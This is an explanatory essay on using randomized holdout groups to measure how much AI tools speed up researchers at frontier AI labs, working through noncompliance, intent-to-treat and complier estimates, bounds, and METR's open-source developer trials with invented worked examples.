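# Withholding AI tools from control groups in AI labs: noncompliance, cost and whether labs would accept it

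## Why an AI company might withhold its tools from some researchers

A holdout group is a set of people from whom an organization temporarily withholds something so that it can compare them with people who have it. Web companies do this when they keep a new feature from some of their users. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) could withhold its AI tools from some of its researchers and compare how much they get done with what researchers who have the tools get done. The difference would be an estimate of uplift, which is the change, positive or negative, that AI tools cause in a person's or team's output.

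An AI company might consider withholding its tools from some researchers because less disruptive ways of measuring uplift don't show how much of the lab's progress AI is causing. But researchers who have come to rely on the tools would lose them for weeks, and the lab would presumably slow down while its rivals did not.

### What the tools do, and who wants to know

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about the use of AI in AI research, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes two main jobs at a lab. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and build the simulated environments in which models train.

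So far, AI tools have helped most with engineering work. An AI assistant answers questions and suggests code, while an agent takes a task, reads the existing code, edits files, runs the result and tries again if it fails. When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, the most common uses of its model Claude were fixing code errors and understanding the codebase. One lab employee told the workshop that he was using internal tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself. There are early signs that AI can help with the scientists' work too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts.

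Outsiders care how much AI speeds up research because the speed-up could make it harder for everyone else to keep up. Toner and colleagues argue that if AI does more of the research, people inside the lab will understand and control less of it, and people outside will have less time to notice and respond to new capabilities. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and could happen in secret. Almost everything the public knows comes from what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues also worry that AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety, which is harder to measure.

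At least one lab also has a safety policy that depends on whether AI is speeding up its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when its models improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than, say, more computing power. Anthropic therefore has to judge what caused the improvement, which it can't determine from a graph of benchmark scores.

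### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google released the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on its new model. One of the report's main findings is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where end-to-end means the whole path from research idea to better model. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google based this finding on the steady rise of its internal capabilities index, and it attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

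*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), a News International article about a late-November interview, reports that AI was writing over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, the code that runs in its real systems. The share of code changes with roughly that much AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, although about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. In the interview, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors) a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities.

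Both accounts may be right. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer gains in mind than those in the report. The accounts could also be compatible for the same months. If the easy improvements had run out and Google's progress would have slowed in 2026 without AI, then AI could be a major factor in the gains even though the trend line stayed straight. Alternatively, AI may have produced a great deal of code that mattered little to the pace, and Kavukcuoglu may be overrating a tool he sees everywhere. A capability index and a tally of AI-written code can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither measures how fast Google would have progressed without the tools.

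Anthropic's models have been improving faster since October 2025, but the cause is still uncertain. The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had full access,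 but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the cause remained unsettled.

Getting from the pace of a whole lab to the uplift of its researchers takes more assumptions. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, goes through them:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
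2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Give the two equal weight, so that the rate of discovery goes with the square root of labor times compute. With compute unchanged, labor must then rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift needed today is higher again, maybe 10 times.

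She calls this very uncertain, and the second step shows why. The same arithmetic would give about 3 to 5 times if labor counted for two thirds of the result rather than half, and 8 to 27 times if it counted for one third. With a holdout group, the company could measure researchers' uplift directly instead of inferring it from a series of guesses, at least for the kinds of work in the trial.

### Asking the staff, or counting the code

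The simplest alternative is to ask people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, most of them outside the big labs, about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap is plausible because AI can save time on work that adds little value. For example, someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon might save a week of work but add little value if the project barely needed the dashboard.

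Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. METR's employees, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

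Labs' internal surveys have been weaker still. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". After a later Anthropic survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for a third party to survey or interview the staff instead. That would help with framing and independence, but the basic difficulty would remain, because respondents would still have to imagine a month of work that never took place.

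Counting code doesn't require anyone to imagine the work without AI, but it measures the wrong thing. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms, in which coding agents greatly increased the code developers produced but not the software their companies shipped. Even impressive output can be hard to value. The Decoder reports that at Anthropic in April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and that the engineer in charge thought a human would have needed four years. That estimate may be right, but it's hard to imagine a manager assigning an engineer to four years of such fixes. Without Claude, most of the errors would probably have remained, so the uplift is the value of removing them.

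### What random assignment adds

Could a lab just compare its heavy AI users with its light ones? The trouble is that they differ in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keen users finish 15 experiments in a month with AI and would have finished 12 without it, because they are faster workers anyway. Their colleagues who avoid AI finish 9. Then:

*observed gap (6) = effect of AI on its users (3) + gap that would exist without AI (3)*

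Only the left-hand side is observable. A researcher can't spend the same month both with and without AI, so nobody can directly observe how the 6 divides.

Random assignment deals with the last term. The lab decides by lot who gets the tool. Researchers assigned the tool form the treated group and the rest form the control group, whether or not they follow the assignment. Because the lot ignores skill, enthusiasm and project difficulty, the groups will differ in these only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow. The control group's output can then be used to estimate what the treated group would have done without AI, which survey respondents are asked to imagine and code counts leave out. Chan and colleagues propose, among other measures, trials that compare people with and without AI, but warn that these take far more effort than a survey.

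Even if everyone cooperates, a holdout group measures what the tool does for individuals or teams, while the underlying question is whether AI makes the lab's models improve faster. METR says its own survey has this limit, because a figure for individual researchers misses changes in how the company organizes itself and research that AI carries out by itself. The choice of outcome also matters. A trial that counted lines of code would have better statistics but still have all the problems of code counts.

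### How a holdout can fail

All of this assumes that researchers follow their random assignment. Any departure from it is called noncompliance. One form is contamination, in which control researchers use AI anyway, either the withheld tool or a substitute. For example, a control engineer whose training run crashes at two in the morning might paste the error log into a chatbot on her phone. Contamination can also happen without anyone breaking the rules. Toner and colleagues describe how labs now use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, so control researchers who write all their code by hand may still be working with data that a model selected.

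The opposite form of noncompliance is a treated researcher who doesn't use the tool, such as a scientist who spends the month working on a proof at the whiteboard and never opens the agent. Take-up is the share of a group that uses the tool. If the tool helps, low take-up among treated researchers and contamination among control researchers both shrink the measured gap between the groups, so a small gap could mean either that the tool helps little or that many researchers didn't follow their assignments. Analysts use intent-to-treat and complier estimates, the standard methods for such trials, to distinguish these two possibilities.

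If a lab's heaviest agent users decline to risk a month without their tools, the trial measures only people with less to lose. This distortion is called selection, and it arises when certain people or tasks never enter a trial or drop out of it. Random assignment doesn't correct it, because it balances only those who agreed to take part. The reluctance could be considerable, since the median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR calls this evidence weak, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and partly because the employer gets most of the benefit of a worker's extra output. It suggests that a future survey should actually take away people's access for a month with some probability, which would amount to a small holdout by lottery.

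Finally, managers can end the trial early. For example, if a rival releases a stronger model in week three, the research director might give everyone at the lab their tools back. At best, this leaves less data and a less precise estimate of the tools' benefit. If the director acts because the control group has fallen badly behind, the estimate also comes out too high, since the trial stops when the gap happens to look large. The temptation to stop early may grow with time. METR expects that trials like this could become more expensive as models improve, because doing a task without AI will take more and more extra effort.

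No frontier lab appears to have published a randomized holdout of its research staff. The available trials studied software developers, office workers, students and novices elsewhere, so they are a poor guide to the size of uplift in a lab. Toner and colleagues point out that lab researchers know their models' strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and that labs build and tune tools for this kind of work, often using new models internally before anyone else has them. That suggests larger gains than in an ordinary office. But gains may be limited because lab researchers often have to wait for computing power, which coding agents can't speed up. A holdout at a lab where AI already writes most of the code would also take away tools that people have reorganized their work around, whereas many of the published trials gave people new tools.

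Evidence about behavior probably applies better to AI labs. If office workers and students use a tool after being told not to, lab staff are unlikely to show more restraint, because they built the tool and know more ways to access it.

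## What intent-to-treat and complier estimates measure

A holdout trial can still produce useful estimates even if more than half of the control researchers keep using AI, provided that the lab records who uses what. The intent-to-treat (ITT) estimate is the difference in average output between the two groups as assigned by lottery, regardless of who used the tools. The complier estimate is the effect of using the tools on people whose use follows their assignment. The lab probably most wants to know how much AI adds to the output of all its researchers, which neither estimate measures.

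An invented lab has 200 researchers. A lottery assigns 100 of them to get the company's AI tools for two months and the other 100 to work without AI. Without AI, every researcher would produce 100 points of output over the two months. By the end, 90 of the researchers given the tools and 60 of the controls have used AI.

### Four kinds of researcher

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, sort the people in a trial by what they would do under each assignment:

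- Compliers use the tool if the lottery gives it to them and go without if it doesn't.
- Always-takers use it in either case.
- Never-takers use it in neither case.
- Defiers use it only if the lottery tells them not to.

Each researcher is in only one group, so the lab can't observe what she would have done in the other. If there are no defiers, the lab can still classify some researchers. A control researcher who uses AI must be an always-taker, and a treated researcher who doesn't use it must be a never-taker. A treated researcher who uses AI could be an always-taker or a complier, and a control researcher who doesn't use it could be a complier or a never-taker.

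The lab can also estimate how common each type is. Because the lottery assigns researchers at random, the two groups should contain about the same mix of types. Sixty percent of controls used AI, so about 60% of researchers are always-takers. Ten percent of the treated group abstained, so about 10% are never-takers. The remaining 30% or so are compliers.

Now suppose that, unknown to the lab, using AI raises an always-taker's output by 50 points and a complier's by 20. Always-takers would plausibly gain more, since people who break a rule to keep a tool presumably get a lot out of it.

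### Deriving the complier estimate

Bloom's *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (1984) deals with a simpler problem, in which some people assigned to a program never turn up. If the control group has no access, there are no always-takers. The no-shows get nothing from the program, so the whole difference between the groups must come from the people who turned up. Dividing the ITT estimate by the share of people assigned to the program who turned up gives the average effect on them. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, 80% of people are compliers and the groups differ by 40, so the effect on compliers is 40 / 0.8 = 50.

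A recent trial with students came close to Bloom's case. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, some with permission to use AI and some without. About 70% of those with permission used it, and almost none of the others did. Students with permission scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards. Dividing that difference by 0.7 gives a gain of about 10 points for those who used AI, assuming permission had no effect on those who had it but didn't use AI. But the session lasted only an hour, with proctors watching, phones put away and the two groups in separate rooms. A lab could hardly impose these controls on its research staff for two months.

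Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that a similar division works when some controls get the treatment too. In the invented lab, it goes like this:

| Type | Share | Output if treated | Output if control | Contribution to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 60% | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Compliers | 30% | 120 | 100 | 6 |
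| Never-takers | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole group | 100% | 136 | 130 | 6 |

Always-takers produce 150 points in both groups, so they cancel out when the lab subtracts one average from the other. Never-takers cancel out too. Only compliers behave differently in the two groups, and they contribute 30% of 20 points, so the ITT estimate is 6 points.

The same cancellation happens with take-up. The treated group's 90% consists of always-takers and compliers, and the control group's 60% consists of always-takers alone, so the difference is the share of compliers. Hence:

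*complier estimate = difference in output / difference in take-up = (136 − 130) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 20*

In symbols, let Z be 1 for researchers assigned the tool and 0 for the others, let D be 1 for those who use it, and let Y be output. Y(1) and Y(0) are a researcher's output with and without AI, and D(1) and D(0) are what she would do in each group. Then:

*(E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0]) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1)=1, D(0)=0]*

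The left-hand side contains only averages that the lab can calculate. The right-hand side is the average effect of AI on compliers, which Imbens and Angrist call the local average treatment effect (LATE) and others call the complier average causal effect (CACE).

The 20 points are also the difference between the compliers' average output with AI and without it. The 90 treated users average 140 points. Sixty of them are always-takers, who average 150, judging by the control group's users, so the other 30, the compliers, must average 120. The 40 controls who abstain average 100. Ten of them are never-takers, who also average 100, judging by the treated group, so the 30 compliers must average 100 too. Imbens and Rubin's *Estimating Outcome Distributions for Compliers in Instrumental Variable Models* extends this method from averages to whole distributions, which would let a lab check whether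 a few compliers account for most of the gain.

### Four assumptions, and how a lab might violate them

The calculation is valid only if the lottery decides who is in which group. Suppose the research director moves five of the strongest control researchers to the treated group because their model is about to launch, and takes five average people in exchange. If each of the five would have produced 40 points more than average in either group, the swap adds 2 points to the treated average and takes 2 from the control average. The ITT estimate rises from 6 to 10, and the complier estimate from 20 to 33. The analyst can avoid this error by leaving all ten people in the groups where the lottery put them and treating the swap as noncompliance. That works only if the lab has a record of the original draw and the director doesn't rerun it.

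Second, assignment must affect output only through use of the tool, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Imbens and Angrist point out that random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because a fair lottery can still change how people work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for trials that compare people with and without AI, lists two ways this could happen. Control participants may become discouraged and put in less effort, or they may work harder to prove they can keep up. Either seems plausible among competitive researchers who have just been assigned to work without the tool.

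Even small reactions matter, because the complier calculation magnifies them. If resentment lowers each control researcher's score by 3 points, the ITT estimate rises from 6 to 9 and the complier estimate from 20 to 30. If rivalry raises each score by 3 points instead, the estimates fall to 3 and 10. The ITT estimate is still a correct measure of the assignment's effect, including any resentment, but the complier estimate is wrong because the calculation includes the effect of resentment in the tool's effect and divides it by 0.3.

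The third assumption is that there are no defiers. A lab could have some if the trial counts any AI use, not just use of the company's agent. For example, a researcher might find the company's agent clumsy and leave it alone if she had it, but if told she couldn't have it, she might get annoyed, buy a subscription to a rival's product and use it every day.

Imbens and Angrist give another case, which resembles how companies work. Two officials screen applicants for a program, and one admits more people than the other. There are no defiers only if the more lenient official would accept everyone the stricter one would, which is unlikely if they weigh several criteria differently. A lab would face this problem if team leads decided which treated researchers got scarce licenses while a committee granted exemptions to controls. The committee might exempt someone whose team lead would have refused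 her a license.

Suppose 5% of the researchers are defiers who gain 50 points from AI, 35% are compliers who gain 20, 55% are always-takers and 5% are never-takers. Take-up is still 90% in the AI group and 60% in the control group. The ITT estimate is now 35% of 20 minus 5% of 50, or 4.5, and dividing it by the 0.3 difference in take-up gives 15. This is below 20, even though every complier and defier gains at least 20 points from AI. With more defiers, or larger gains among them, the estimate could be negative. Kowalski's *Counting Defiers* develops a way to estimate how many defiers there are, but the standard calculation assumes there are none.

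Finally, one researcher's assignment must not change a colleague's output. This may be the least realistic assumption in a lab. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, notes that it isn't reasonable in many economic settings, and mentions a job-training experiment in which the average effect changed substantially with the size of the program in each labor market. Researchers at a lab share code, so if treated engineers fix bugs in a shared training library, the controls benefit too and the measured gap shrinks. Researchers also compete for computing power. If the treated group thinks up experiments faster and fills the queue for the company's chips, the controls wait longer and the gap grows. Part of the measured gain is then output that the treated group took from the controls, and it would vanish if everyone had the tool. As with morale, a shift of 3 points in the controls' output moves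 the complier estimate by 10 points.

Such interference also distorts the ITT estimate when the lab wants to know what would happen if it gave the tool to everyone or to no one.

### Why neither estimate is the effect on the whole lab

Researchers would gain an average of 36 points if everyone in the lab could use AI, compared with nobody being able to. Always-takers are 60% of staff and gain 50 points each, which adds 30 points to the average. Compliers are 30% of staff and gain 20 points each, which adds 6. Never-takers gain nothing because they wouldn't use it.

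The ITT estimate of 6 is far lower because always-takers use AI in both groups. The lab never sees them work without it, so their gain of 50 points, which accounts for 30 of the 36, doesn't appear in any comparison between the groups. The complier estimate corrects for the small difference in take-up, but it averages only over the 30% of researchers whose behavior the trial changed.

Assuming that all users gain as much as compliers do would understate the whole-lab effect in this example. Ninety percent of the researchers would use AI, so the estimate would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is half the true figure. Angrist, in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice*, calls efforts to get from the complier effect to a population average "inherently speculative". In a lab, the complier effect would usually understate the gains of other users, because the researchers who ignore the rule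 are probably those who benefit most. But some people might break the rule out of habit, or because writing code by hand is tedious, and gain very little output.

The following formula shows how much the lab doesn't know:

*whole-lab effect = 6 + 0.6 × (average effect on always-takers)*

The whole-lab effect is 6 points if always-takers gain nothing from AI and 66 points if they gain 100. The trial's data would be the same in both cases, as long as always-takers produced 150 points with AI.

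If the lab could completely cut off the control group's access to AI, the former always-takers would work without it when assigned to do so, which would make them compliers. The controls would average 100 points, the ITT estimate would be 36, and dividing by the take-up difference of 0.9 would give an effect of 40 points per user. Whether someone is a complier therefore depends on the trial, and in this case on how hard the lab tries to enforce the rule. Swanson and Hernán (2014) make this point against treating compliers as the people whose behavior can be changed, since a different way of changing behavior would make different people compliers.

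Even if nobody in the control group uses the AI tools, a trial can't measure every effect. *Complier General Causal Effect in Randomized Controlled Trials with One-Sided Noncompliance* (Tang, Ma and Zhao, 2026) examines what a trial can identify when only the treated group departs from its assignment. The effect on never-takers remains unknown because nobody ever sees them use the treatment, and so does the effect of making everyone use it. A lab that wants to know what its tools contribute doesn't need either effect, since never-takers contribute nothing to the 36, but a lab that is considering making AI use compulsory needs both.

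### The cost in precision

Contamination also makes the estimates noisier relative to what the lab wants to know. Say the ITT estimate of 6 has a standard error of 4, which means that repeated trials of this size would typically miss by about 4 points through chance alone. A 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14. Dividing the estimate by 0.3 also divides its error by 0.3:

*standard error of the complier estimate ≈ 4 / 0.3 ≈ 13*

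The complier estimate is therefore 20, with an interval from about −6 to 46, or from a small loss to a gain of nearly half a researcher's normal output. The intent-to-treat and complier estimates are both 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the division adds no evidence. To reduce the complier estimate's standard error to 4, the lab would need about eleven times as many researchers, or more than 2,200.

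This calculation treats the take-up gap of 30 percentage points as exact, but the lab has to estimate the gap too. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly 19 to 41 points. Allowing for this uncertainty can make the standard error somewhat larger or smaller than 13, depending on how output and use vary together. The Department of Labor's *The Green Jobs and Health Care Impact Evaluation* (2017) compares three ways to do the calculation for trials with no-shows: Bloom's simple correction, the instrumental-variables formula (the general method that Imbens and Angrist use) and the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data.

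The AI evaluation guidelines would require even more precision, because they recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for novel claims about AI's effects, which means an estimate about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an ITT estimate of 6, the invented lab would need around 700 researchers to have even about a 50% chance of meeting that threshold. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) mentions both low compliance and imprecise estimates in field trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot.

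### Two comparisons that undo the lottery

A manager who sees an ITT estimate of 6 may object that the groups look similar because 60 of the controls were using AI. The manager might suggest comparing the people who used AI with the people who didn't, which statisticians call an as-treated comparison. The lab could instead exclude everyone who broke the rules and compare the treated researchers who used AI with the controls who abstained, which is a per-protocol comparison.

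Both replace the groups that the lottery made with groups that people chose for themselves, so they have the same flaw as comparing heavy AI users with light ones. People who choose a treatment, as Imbens puts it, "are different to begin with". Dropping the violators has this flaw even though everyone left in the data followed the rules, because it removes different kinds of people from each side. The lab drops 10 never-takers from the treated group and 60 always-takers from the controls. Always-takers then make up two thirds of the remaining treated researchers and none of the remaining controls.

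In the original example, users produce 44 points more than non-users, which is the true average effect on the people who used AI during the trial. The per-protocol comparison gives 40, the true average for everyone who would use AI if they had access. Both comparisons match true effects only because the example arbitrarily assumes that every researcher would produce 100 points without AI. The table shows the results if always-takers would instead produce 80 or 120 points without AI, while AI still adds 50 points to their output and 20 to the compliers'.

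| Always-takers' output without AI | ITT estimate | Complier estimate | Users minus non-users | After dropping violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 20 | 28 | 27 |
| 100 | 6 | 20 | 44 | 40 |
| 120 | 6 | 20 | 60 | 53 |

The effect of AI is the same in every row. The first two estimates stay the same too, because each group has the same number of always-takers and their baseline cancels out. The last two vary by around 30 points, and the lab can't know which row applies to it. Both overstate the benefit of AI if the keenest users are also the fastest workers, and understate it if people rely on AI because they are struggling.

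The guidelines allow researchers to exclude people from a trial using criteria registered in advance, and ask them to report how many people they excluded, why, and the results of a second analysis that includes those people. Excluding people who left the company before the lottery is harmless, but excluding controls who used AI is not, because who gets removed then depends on the treatment itself.

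### When use is a matter of degree

So far we have assumed that each researcher either uses AI or doesn't, but real use varies much more. Lobentanzer describes a trial at UCLA that gave 238 physicians either one of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, or no scribe. About 85% of the physicians with a scribe used it at least once, but the group used scribes in only 30 to 34% of its visits. One of the two products cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%. Dividing by 0.85 gives a saving of about 11% for a physician who used it at all, while dividing by about a third gives nearly 30% for a visit in which the physician used it. Both estimates could be right, since they measure different effects, but the second also assumes that a scribe saves no time in visits where the physician doesn't use it.

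The kind of use can matter as much as the amount. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and found that 61% of users had used AI as a sort of tutor, 9% had it do the work for them and 27% did both. A week later, working without AI, the students who had used it as a tutor or in both ways still did better than the control group, but those who had only had it do the work no longer wrote better essays than the control group. The students chose how to use AI, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. It would not have been visible in a log that recorded only whether each student used AI.

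A lab has to decide how much use counts as using the tool, and the choice changes the complier estimate. The guidelines' example is using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Suppose that only 50% of the invented lab's treated researchers and 30% of its controls meet that standard. The ITT estimate is still 6 because the output data are the same, but the take-up difference is now 0.2, so the complier estimate is 6 / 0.2 = 30.

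The stricter definition also breaks the assumption behind Bloom's correction, because a treated researcher who uses AI for half her tasks now counts as a non-user even though it raised her output. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1998), in *Accounting for Dropouts in Evaluations of Social Programs*, found that partial participation typically violates this assumption in training programs, where some people attend for a while before dropping out. The difference in output includes partial users' gains, but the difference in take-up doesn't count them as users. Dividing the first by the second therefore attributes their gains to the researchers who do count as users.

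Substitutes could cause a bigger error in a lab. Suppose the always-takers in the control group can't use the company's agents and use a chatbot on their phones instead, so their output is 140 points rather than 150. They still count as AI users in both groups under a yes-or-no measure, so the take-up difference is still 0.3. But the control average falls from 130 to 124, and the ITT estimate rises to 12. The complier estimate becomes 40, although AI still adds only 20 points to a complier's output. The extra 20 comes entirely from always-takers having better tools in the treatment group than in the control group. The ITT estimate of 12 is still a fair measure of what official access adds.

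One response is to measure how much people use the tools, such as by hours or share of tasks. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects*, by Angrist and Imbens, extends the method to treatments that vary in intensity. The estimate is a weighted average of the effects of an extra unit of use, with more weight on the amounts of use that the lottery changed most. A sensible unit is hard for a lab to find, because an hour spent asking a chatbot about syntax has little in common with an hour in which twenty agents run experiments.

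### What bounds can add

Calculating the whole-lab effect also requires knowing what always-takers would produce without AI. Nobody observes this, but it can be bounded. Suppose that researchers can only produce between 0 and 200 points in two months. Always-takers average 150 with AI, so their average effect must lie between 150 − 200 = −50 and 150 − 0 = 150. Putting these into the formula gives a whole-lab effect between −24 and 96.

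That range is too wide to be of much use, but it relies on very little. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues discuss several methods for bounding an average effect in this way, and the general pattern is that each additional assumption buys a narrower range. For the invented lab, two assumptions would help a lot:

1. AI doesn't lower always-takers' output on average. Imbens discusses an old model in which people choose between hunting and fishing, and each picks whichever brings in the larger catch. If that is how people choose, what they would have caught in the other occupation can't be more than what they did catch. By the same reasoning, always-takers use AI because it makes them more productive, so the effect on them is at least 0 and the whole-lab effect is at least 6.
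2. Without AI, always-takers would produce at least as much as compliers do, which is 100 points. The effect on them is then at most 50, and the whole-lab effect at most 36.

Together, these reduce the range to 6 to 36, before allowing for chance error. The true value is at the top of that range.

Both assumptions could be wrong. People may misjudge whether AI makes them faster. In the METR trial, developers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. A researcher might also use AI because she likes it, even if it does little for her output. The second assumption seems reasonable if always-takers are the lab's most capable people, but it fails if they have let their own coding skills lapse after a year or two of delegating to AI. In that case, 36 would be a lower bound rather than an upper bound. Records of the same people's output from before they had AI could help settle this,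 although their projects and skills will have changed since then.

For a lab with heavy contamination, reporting a range like this is more honest than reporting either point estimate of how much AI adds. The range would also show how much the answer depends on assumptions about the people who ignored the rule.

### Which estimate to report

The ITT estimate is better for deciding whether to hand out a tool under similar conditions. If the invented lab is considering paying for licenses, and staff without one will keep using whatever AI they can find, then licenses add about 6 points per researcher, and budgeting for 20 would be a mistake. Lobentanzer similarly argues that an organization's benefit from procurement depends on the take-up it achieves, not what it assumed when buying. The ITT estimate also remains valid despite resentment, defiers and disagreement about what counts as use.

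The complier estimate is better for finding out whether the tool itself works. Suppose the lab repeats the trial a year later and contamination has risen to 75%, with never-takers still at 10%. Compliers are now 15% of the staff. If they still gain 20 points each, the complier estimate is still 20, but the ITT estimate falls by half to 3, and a careless reader would conclude that the tool had got worse. The complier estimate also suits encouragement designs, in which everyone has access and the lottery decides only who is encouraged to use the tool.

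Swanson and Hernán question whether the effect on compliers is worth estimating, asking why anyone should be primarily interested in a subgroup whose membership changes from one analysis to the next. By their account, even Imbens regards this effect as a second choice, though sometimes a useful one. Their objection is especially strong at a lab with heavy contamination, where the compliers are the people who didn't mind losing AI tools enough to break the rule. The compliers' gains from the tools are probably the least important part of the lab's uplift.

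The AI evaluation guidelines recommend making the ITT estimate the main analysis and using the complier estimate as a sensitivity check. They also say that the two measure different effects and that trials should report them separately. This is good advice, but their description of the complier effect as the effect on participants who used the AI could mislead a lab, because it is true only if the controls can't use it. In the invented lab, the 90 treated researchers who used AI gained 40 points on average, twice the complier estimate, because 60 of them were always-takers, who gained more than the compliers.

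Under the guidelines, researchers should also specify which quantity they are estimating before they collect data. This matters because an analyst of the invented trial could truthfully report 6, 20, 40 or 44 points from the same 200 people, depending on the method.

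## METR's developer trials and the people who would not work without AI

In the invented lab, all 200 researchers stayed in the data, even those who ignored the lottery. A real trial can also lose people and tasks before any lottery, and dividing by take-up doesn't correct for their absence. METR had this problem in the second of two trials with open-source developers, who work on software whose code anyone can read and help to improve. In early 2025, METR found developers willing to do about half their tasks without AI, and they mostly kept to the rules. When it tried again from August, more developers refused to take part, and many of those who joined withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

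### The first trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that 16 developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The tasks took about two hours each and included bug fixes, new features and other work the developers wanted to do anyway.

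METR randomized tasks rather than people. Each developer sent in a list of tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. When it wasn't, the developer could not use any generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model. Search engines were allowed, although some of them use AI internally.

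Each developer was therefore in the treatment group for some tasks and the control group for others, so METR could compare developers with themselves. Everyone who took part also had to give up AI for about half the work.

METR estimated the effect with a regression, where *b* measures the effect of allowing AI:

*log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI)*

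The last term corrects for chance differences in difficulty. In the raw averages, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder because AI was allowed or disallowed by coin flip. After the correction, AI-allowed tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Because developers could choose not to use AI on these tasks, this is an intent-to-treat estimate of how being allowed to use AI affected their times.

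To check compliance, METR asked developers to record their screens and hired people to label a sample of the recordings. Developers had used AI in 3 of 54 recordings of AI-disallowed tasks, or about 6%, and at least one of these violations seemed to be an accident. They had gone without AI in about 16% of 44 recordings of AI-allowed tasks. AI use was therefore about 78 percentage points higher when AI was allowed (84% versus 6%). Dividing the measured effect by 0.78 (in logarithms, to match the regression) turns a slowdown of 19% into one of about 25% for tasks on which AI use followed the random assignment. Even this small correction may be too large, because the 84% leaves out AI autocomplete, which developers used on the vast majority of AI-allowed tasks.

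The true violation rate may have been higher than 6%. METR's labelers started with the shorter recordings, so they didn't see a random sample. METR had also removed one developer for widespread cheating in the first batch of tasks. The comparison among the remaining developers was still fair, because METR removed all of this developer's tasks, including those where AI was allowed. But the trial lost someone who was apparently unwilling to work without AI, the kind of person a lab would most want to learn about.

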